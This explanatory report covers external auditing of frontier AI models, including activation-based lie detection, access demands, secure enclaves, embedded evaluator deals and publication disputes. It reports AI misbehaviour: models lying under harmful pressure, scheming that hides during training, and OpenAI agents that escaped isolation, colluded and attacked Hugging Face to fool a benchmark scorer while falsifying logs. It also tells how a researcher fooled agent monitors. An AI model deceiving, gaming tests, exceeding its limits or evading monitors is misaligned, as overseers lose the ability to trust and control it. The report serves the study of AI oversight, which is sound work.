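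The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind used in training and 0.67 on three new kinds. In one, the model falsely denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful intention. In another, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. In the third, similar pressure from a harmful request was applied, and the model chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The detectors did worst on this kind, with an AUROC of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

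More access or data sometimes made this worse. For the third kind of lie, the AUROC was highest when the auditor had token probabilities but no hidden layers. With hidden layers, performance on new kinds of lie tended to decline beyond about 560 training transcripts, even as performance on the familiar kind kept improving. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the network had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. The results for Llama fit this explanation, since performance dropped least on the kind of lie whose system prompts could also contain such an instruction.

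An auditor training a lie detector should probably collect more kinds of lie before collecting thousands of examples of one kind. Goyal and colleagues did not test this, because they trained every detector on a single kind of lie.

An audit can also need more computing power than these experiments used. A detector with 30,000 weights, the largest in the lie task, takes very little compute to run, whereas training a natural language autoencoder can take many GPUs. Access to one layer may also not be enough for every audit. The networks received each layer's activations averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers, which could hide a signal that appears at one token. Other tools, such as verbalizers, depend heavily on the choice of layer.

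### What Apollo Research and AVERI want

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits, argues that outside evaluators need more access than developers now give them. At a minimum, it recommends access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, model versions with fewer safety measures, and the relevant tools. Its main reason is that models may recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and it says evaluators should assume this happens in every black-box test.

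Apollo Research also asks for steerable endpoints, which let an evaluator send a prompt and have the developer's servers suppress a chosen direction in the model's activations while it replies, such as the direction for "this is a test". It asks for this only where the developer already uses such steering in its own safety tests.

A broader demand is parity, meaning that outsiders should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer shows that this is unnecessary or that another method works as well. For example, cheema describes how Anthropic's team used interpretability tools to review audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2. Under parity, an outside evaluator could demand the same tools.

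Parity is easier to enforce than a general right to "sufficient" access, because developers often disclose in their own reports what their staff used. But under parity, a company that never examines activations would not have to give auditors access to them, while a company that examines them carefully would have to share its methods. The minimum list matters because it would apply to both companies.

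Goyal and colleagues' results partly support this case. Activations clearly helped to detect familiar lies, and auditors could not catch substituted answers from predictions alone. The results give less support to the idea that deeper access always produces a better audit, because most of the benefit for lies came from one layer, and access to hidden layers made detection worse for one new kind of lie. A developer could reasonably use these findings to argue for sharing one or two layers first and adding more if the auditor shows a need.

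The findings are not evidence against steerable endpoints, because Goyal and colleagues only read activations and never altered them. They also provide little evidence for or against Apollo Research's claim that it is harder for training to suppress a signal in the activations than one in the text. Testing that claim would require training models to hide their lies and then comparing detectors with and without access to internals.

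Goyal and colleagues say that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, while Charnock and colleagues say that one kind of access can't replace another. Both can be right, because whether a substitute works depends on the task. Having more transcripts nearly made up for not having activations when detecting familiar lies, but no number of queries did so when detecting substituted answers. A contract should therefore start with the claim the audit will test, then list the access, data and computing power needed to test it.

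### Before release

Testing before release gives the developer time to fix a fault or delay the model. But every extra day of testing the final version can postpone the release, which puts pressure on developers to keep testing short, as in those three-day windows. A developer can avoid the delay by sharing an earlier version, but the model may then change significantly before customers get it. An auditor who used probes on the earlier version's internals would at least have to recheck each probe's cut-off on the released version.

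### During training

An auditor can also start while the developer is still training the model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not want.

A scheming model can arguably escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. The final version might meet both conditions even if earlier versions did not. For example, a model that is just starting to game its training may have to work out how in its chain of thought, but later do it without writing out its reasoning.

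Apollo Research describes three types of assessment:

1. In a **checkpoint evaluation**, the auditor tests snapshots of the model from different points in training. The developer can run the tests and return the transcripts, or let the auditor query the snapshots directly. Direct access is more useful because the auditor can follow up a suspicious answer.
2. In a **data inspection**, the auditor examines example conversations, the tasks and automated graders used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks. These records can show whether training actually rewarded scheming, which tests on snapshots cannot establish.
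3. In a **process review**, the developer provides a log of what went wrong in training and how it responded. Suppose it sees alarming reasoning and trains the model on nicer-looking examples. One such correction may be harmless, but after many of them the model may have learned to write acceptable reasoning rather than to stop misbehaving.

Apollo Research thinks developers can try the first type immediately, starting with tests they run themselves. For data inspections, it suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the training data used between two neighbouring snapshots that behave very differently. It expects none of this to delay a release, because the work can go on during training.

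The case is plausible but speculative. Nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge in ordinary training, so nobody knows how to test for one properly. A longer version of the post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, estimates a roughly 50% or greater chance that scheming, if it arises, will be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect at the end. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic models already reason about their graders during training. The estimate assumes that developers do not train directly against the chain of thought, because doing so could remove the evidence. Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in the proposal.

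Giving outside auditors earlier snapshots of the model would be useful even if the estimate is too high, because they could check comparisons like the one Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4.6. With only the final model, they would have to rely on the developer's account.

### After release

Anyone can test a public model without special permission, but safety filters and query limits can hide what it is capable of. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code therefore expects outsiders monitoring a model after release to receive the versions with the fewest safety measures, with the chain of thought visible. They also want evaluators to keep access to a version after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

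After an incident, an auditor needs records of what happened and access to the model involved. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun the situation with small changes, which is how an auditor would normally test an explanation of a model's behaviour.

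Auditors can get much deeper access when no release date is approaching. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher took the place of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort.

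## Giving auditors access without exposing the model

When an audit examines a model's internals, both the developer and the auditor have secrets to protect. The developer's main fear is that someone will copy the weights, and this has happened before. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Smaller leaks can also harm the developer. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) points out that even the size of the weights or of the code that serves the model can be highly sensitive.

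The auditor fears that its tests will leak. If it sends them through an ordinary interface, the developer's servers receive them as plain text, and they may end up in training data even if nobody intends it. A later model could then score well because it has seen the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep the tests, but the auditor has to trust that promise. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

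A developer could also give the auditor a better-behaved version of the model than the one customers use, or return answers to inputs other than the ones the auditor submitted, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

### A secure enclave audit, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it. A secure enclave uses hardware to prevent this. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and the debugging features that could monitor or alter a program are switched off.

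The invented audit of the customer-service assistant could run in an enclave as follows.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program. It will run the model on the 2,000 test conversations, apply the probe to the activations and release one score per reply. Both sides read the code to check that it sends nothing else out.

2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the tests and the probe. They upload the encrypted files but keep the keys.

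3. The enclave starts and computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The chip signs the hash with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. It also sends a fresh random number that the signed reply must include, so that nobody can replay an old reply. If everything matches, each side releases its key.

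4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the program. Neither side can watch.

5. A filter checks that the output consists of 2,000 scores in the agreed format and releases them. The enclave then deletes its contents and shuts down.

If the developer and auditor read each other's code, the auditor may learn how the model is built and the developer may learn what the auditor is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding arrays of numbers. This protects the auditor's tests, but it doesn't show that the hidden code runs the model unaltered. Steering a model also only requires adding arrays, so a developer could in principle hide a step that makes the model behave better during the audit.

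A hash of the software does not identify the weights. The program can hash the weights too, but the auditor still needs evidence that customers get the same ones. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public registry, where users could check that they are dealing with the audited system. This would require the developer to serve customers from hardware that can produce the same kind of proof.

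### What both sides must still trust

Enclaves reduce the number of parties an auditor has to trust, but not to zero. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer's account of them, and a flaw in any layer above could expose the data.

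Such flaws occur in practice. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author believes in the technology, describes a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system, and advises users to remain cautious. A developer whose weights a foreign state might want to steal would therefore still need guarded buildings, vetted staff and controls on what leaves the enclave.

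Those controls matter because even a perfect enclave cannot protect what the agreed program releases. Activations are the hardest outputs to release safely. Suppose one step in a model multiplies two numbers by a 2×2 table of weights. If the input (1, 0) gives (3, 5), then the table's first column is (3, 5). If (0, 1) gives (2, 7), the second column is (2, 7). For a table with 8,000 rows and columns, an auditor who had the inputs and outputs for 8,000 sufficiently varied tokens could solve for all 64 million weights. Layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplication, which makes exact recovery much harder, but activations from neighbouring layers would still be very useful for training an imitation.

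How much a dishonest auditor could leak depends on how much data the audit exports. If the 2,000 conversations contained a million tokens, the activations from a single layer would come to 8 billion numbers. One 32-bit score per conversation comes to only 8,000 bytes. An auditor who hid pieces of the weights in the scores would need about 93 million such audits to copy a model with 744 billion one-byte weights. However, 8,000 bytes is more than enough to hold a small trade secret, such as the number of layers.

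Exported activations can also reveal the auditor's tests, because verbalizers can recover some of the original text from the activations. Developer staff who inspect the exports for stolen secrets may learn the test questions. An automatic filter avoids this, but it limits the auditor to outputs that both sides approved in advance, so each new idea during the audit may require another code review.

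### A design for reading internals in an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to solve this problem by combining an enclave with a standard interface and a controlled export channel. The interface gives the auditor analytical signals from inside the model but not the weights. The export channel limits how much anyone could extract. The design comes in three arrangements that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another.

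The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface as a design that "requires implementation and empirical validation". The interface would distinguish the design from existing enclave systems, so nobody yet knows how well the design would protect a real model or how much it would hamper an auditor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a similar gap across the field between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

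### The Pour Demain trial

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has tested whether an interpretability tool can run in an enclave. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips and read the model's activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave protection slowed processing by 33% to 38% with the tool attached. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform and has a commercial interest in the result.

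Most of this slowdown occurs because the tool turns off a feature that lets the graphics chip (GPU) replay recorded instructions. The GPU normally needs hundreds of separate instructions from the main processor to produce one token. To save time, the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But a replay skips the code that the tool runs at each layer to copy activations, so the tool has to disable recording and the main processor has to send every instruction individually. Enclave protection encrypts the traffic between the two chips, so the delay it adds grows with the number of exchanges.

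Tinfoil's timings separate the two effects:

| How the model ran | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

These timings seem to come from another model, because Tinfoil gives GLM-5.1's slowdown as 6.7% with recording on and 33.4% with the tool. In both sets of figures, turning off recording accounts for nearly all of the extra slowdown, and the tool's own code adds a few percentage points at most.

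The percentages leave out a larger slowdown from turning off recording, which made the model about three and a half times slower even without an enclave. An auditor who goes from normal running to the full set-up would wait almost five times as long, and most of the added wait would come from turning off recording, not from encryption.

Much of this should be avoidable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off recording only for the layers under examination. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that includes copying the activations in the recording, so every replay repeats the copying. That system was built to monitor models in use rather than to audit them.

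OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event held with Pour Demain, puts the overhead at 5% to 7% on a model of this size. That matches Tinfoil's figure for GLM-5.1 without vllm-lens, so it is too low for an audit that reads activations with the current version of that tool. Even ordinary use can have a higher overhead. In one set of tests on an H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead fell from 38.3% to 11.2% as inputs got longer. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and settings remove most of the overhead.

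The trial suggests that speed is a manageable problem. It provides much less evidence about security, because anyone can download GLM-5.1 and so nobody had a reason to steal it. A developer of a closed model would want to see skilled attackers try to get secrets past the export controls.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 did involve real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, the audit institute, tested it with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never run on any model.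 The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined is a non-profit whose PySyft software coordinated the exchange of code and approvals. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset.

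The pilot protected the test prompts and the weights, but evaluators did not see the model's internals and judged only its responses, as in any black-box test. The pilot therefore addressed the concern that tests could leak, but it did not settle how to release information about activations safely.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the weaknesses. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Google's own services also signed and verified the proof of what software was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here the cloud provider was also the company under evaluation. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the term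 "double-blind" suggests, though less than if they had sent their prompts through an ordinary interface.

Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the effort spent on legal agreements and code review, not computing power. If every audit has to repeat that work, enclaves will suit large, planned audits better than a three-day test before release.

### On-site work and staged remote access

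An auditor can instead work at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. METR's later work inside OpenAI and Anthropic shows that it is feasible, at least on a small scale. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems.

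Remote access can begin with queries and move on to scores calculated from activations, then to selected activations, as the auditor shows a need for each. To decide which safeguards each stage requires, a developer could start with the matrix of access and risk that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They developed it with the help of 39 experts and funding from Google. These are some of its ratings:

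| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

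Even queries carry a medium risk of theft, so Hurel and colleagues want safeguards at every level of access, including logged sessions and credentials that expire automatically. For access to weights, they also want enclaves or systems that block exports.

The ratings are approximate, and the categories are too broad to determine what access an auditor of internals should get. "Reading internals" covers both reading activations from one layer and downloading all the weights, which makes theft easy. "Changing internals" covers both temporary steering and permanent edits to the weights. A developer who relied on the table alone might refuse a low-risk request because it is in the same row as a dangerous one.

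The matrix also doesn't compare on-site with remote work, but its categories help show the trade-off. On site, the weights never leave the developer's systems, and the company can end access by closing an account and taking back a badge. The auditor can follow up on a surprising result immediately, question the engineers and read internal documents. But on-site work also exposes the auditor to unrelated secrets, the developer's machines process the tests in readable form, and the auditor has no independent proof of which model it examined. An enclave can protect the tests and provide much of that proof, but the auditor gets only the results that the agreed program produces.

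An audit could use both on-site access and an enclave. The auditors could explore the model on site with half of their test conversations, then use the enclave to test the resulting claim on the other half, which the developer has never seen.

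## Who appoints the auditor, sets the scope and publishes the results

A developer can give an auditor every activation in a model and still control what the public learns. It can do this without falsifying any measurement, by choosing a lenient auditor, ruling out awkward questions, or cutting the worst findings from the report.

When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, AI developers negotiated their own contracts with outside assessors, rarely made the terms public, and could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Such influence could let a company hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report. If each of five auditors independently has a 60% chance of finding a fault in a model, a company that hires one of them gets a clean report 40% of the time. A company that hires all five and publishes the most favourable report gets a clean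 one 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), even if every auditor does honest work. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for auditors in this way.

An auditor that hopes for another contract also has a reason not to offend the company that pays it. An unpaid evaluator is still under this pressure because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Developers sometimes refuse permission. For example, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

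### Lessons from other industries

Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The main lessons they draw from such industries are that companies have a poor record when they check their own work, and that confidentiality is not a good reason to keep auditors out. Companies already show sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems.

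Auditors also need oversight. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

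The accreditation programme would have several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm with a good record in cybersecurity would not automatically qualify to interpret probes. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors who followed established good practice would get some legal protection for work done in good faith.

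These rules would make it harder to hide a conflict of interest, but the audited company could still pay the auditor. Accounting has the same problem, since listed companies pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in a common fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Pooling would weaken the link between a company's payment and its audit result, but only if someone other than the developers decided who received the money.

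### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use or status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
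| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

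An auditor with white-box access may still have to trust the developer about which model produced the activations, so such access alone does not place an audit high on this scale.

The levels also cover computing hardware and company governance, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Auditors who examined only the model could find it honest and still miss that nobody was monitoring thousands of copies of it.

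### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the agreed scope matters. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face.

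For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

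The agreement did not cover most of what someone would need to know to prevent a repeat. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. The period under investigation ended on 13 July. OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards since May and compromising the company's systems after 13 July.

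METR wanted investigations to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation can establish basic facts sooner.

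The researchers could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution was defensible, but it ruled out experiments. For example, many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and nobody could rerun the model to test whether it still cheated when the tasks were possible. The researchers worked from messages and from transcripts with raw chains of thought, not from activations.

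For the researchers' first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of model internals could check a developer's selection of activations in a similar way.

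The investigation, though narrow in scope, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of some of their own actions, although every case the researchers found was a small test.

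One weakness of these findings is that a model under investigation helped to sort the evidence. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level account of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This safeguard is useful because readers at least learn whether the conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see.

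METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced some of its researchers' decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but if a careful, unpaid evaluator feels this pressure, banning payment will not be enough to make auditors independent.

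*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* is a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The comparison fits because an airline cannot choose who investigates a crash or what they may ask.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. Apollo Research had argued that auditors should see more of training, and the Hugging Face incident gave it a concrete example. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful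 external testing* (2026) contends that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, responded on 18 September with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

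1. **Independence.** A developer must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. **Variety.** Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
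4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

The fifth condition is a version of the parity that Apollo Research wants, so it might not cover activations at a company whose staff never read them. The third condition's exception for intellectual property could also become very broad, because almost everything about a frontier model's design is valuable to a competitor. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in the work as well as expertise.

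Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The Forum's first condition allows payment that does not depend on the result. Its ban on other significant business is harder for a large consultancy to comply with, because such firms earn money by helping clients adopt AI.

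### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both people said the companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

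Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

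Anthropic's arrangement gives it the most control over the firms with the least experience. Inexperienced firms probably make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those without a power of approval. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while protecting the conclusions from undue influence.

The companies have a reasonable case for secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious people, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine this material privately and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. Both companies also worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to a competitor.

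Audit results can be hard to redact because the same fact may be both a trade secret and part of the evidence. Suppose an auditor finds that removing a direction at layer 70 makes a model admit to sabotage. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment needs to know the layer, but publishing it reveals that the model has at least 70 layers. The published report could say "a layer in the second half of the model" instead and lose little. But if the finding is that a certain kind of training data taught the model to deceive, removing the description of the data would remove most of the finding.

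Reuters also learned of proposals to have company employees watch the embedded teams and to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. Each would reduce the risk of leaks but somewhat weaken the audit. Employees may speak less freely to evaluators when a colleague is observing. An evaluator limited to one company cannot compare it with others while working there, and has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

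### The agreements that followed

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, two public reports |
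| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks on site |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo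 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

These terms are considerably better than an unlimited right to redact, because a developer can't hide a finding without a public statement that something is missing. But readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence was decisive, and the rule about conversations gives OpenAI some control over what its employees can reveal.

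NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found access under the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to start the pilot.

Goodfire's part of the pilot is the most important for audits of model internals, but it is also the least like an audit. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and its brief is the only one of the four built around internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's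 models safer, but a company that wants outsiders to trust a claim about its model's internals would need an assessor with Goodfire's tools and Apollo Research's publication terms.

### Conflicts that disclosure does not remove

The Forum has its own standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to adopt. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules leave large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs at the audited company, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could receive a lucrative job offer from a developer halfway through an evaluation and still satisfy the standard. Evaluators' donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want would close part of the gap in employment checks,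 and OpenAI's pilot protocols include some. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure METR acknowledged, which comes from the promise of future access.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, goes further, arguing that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies at all and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from the companies. The second point has some merit when an audit covers little. If the public reads "no problems found" after a three-day test as evidence of safety, critics have to prove that a problem exists. This mistake is much harder for readers to make when the report states the audit's catch rate.

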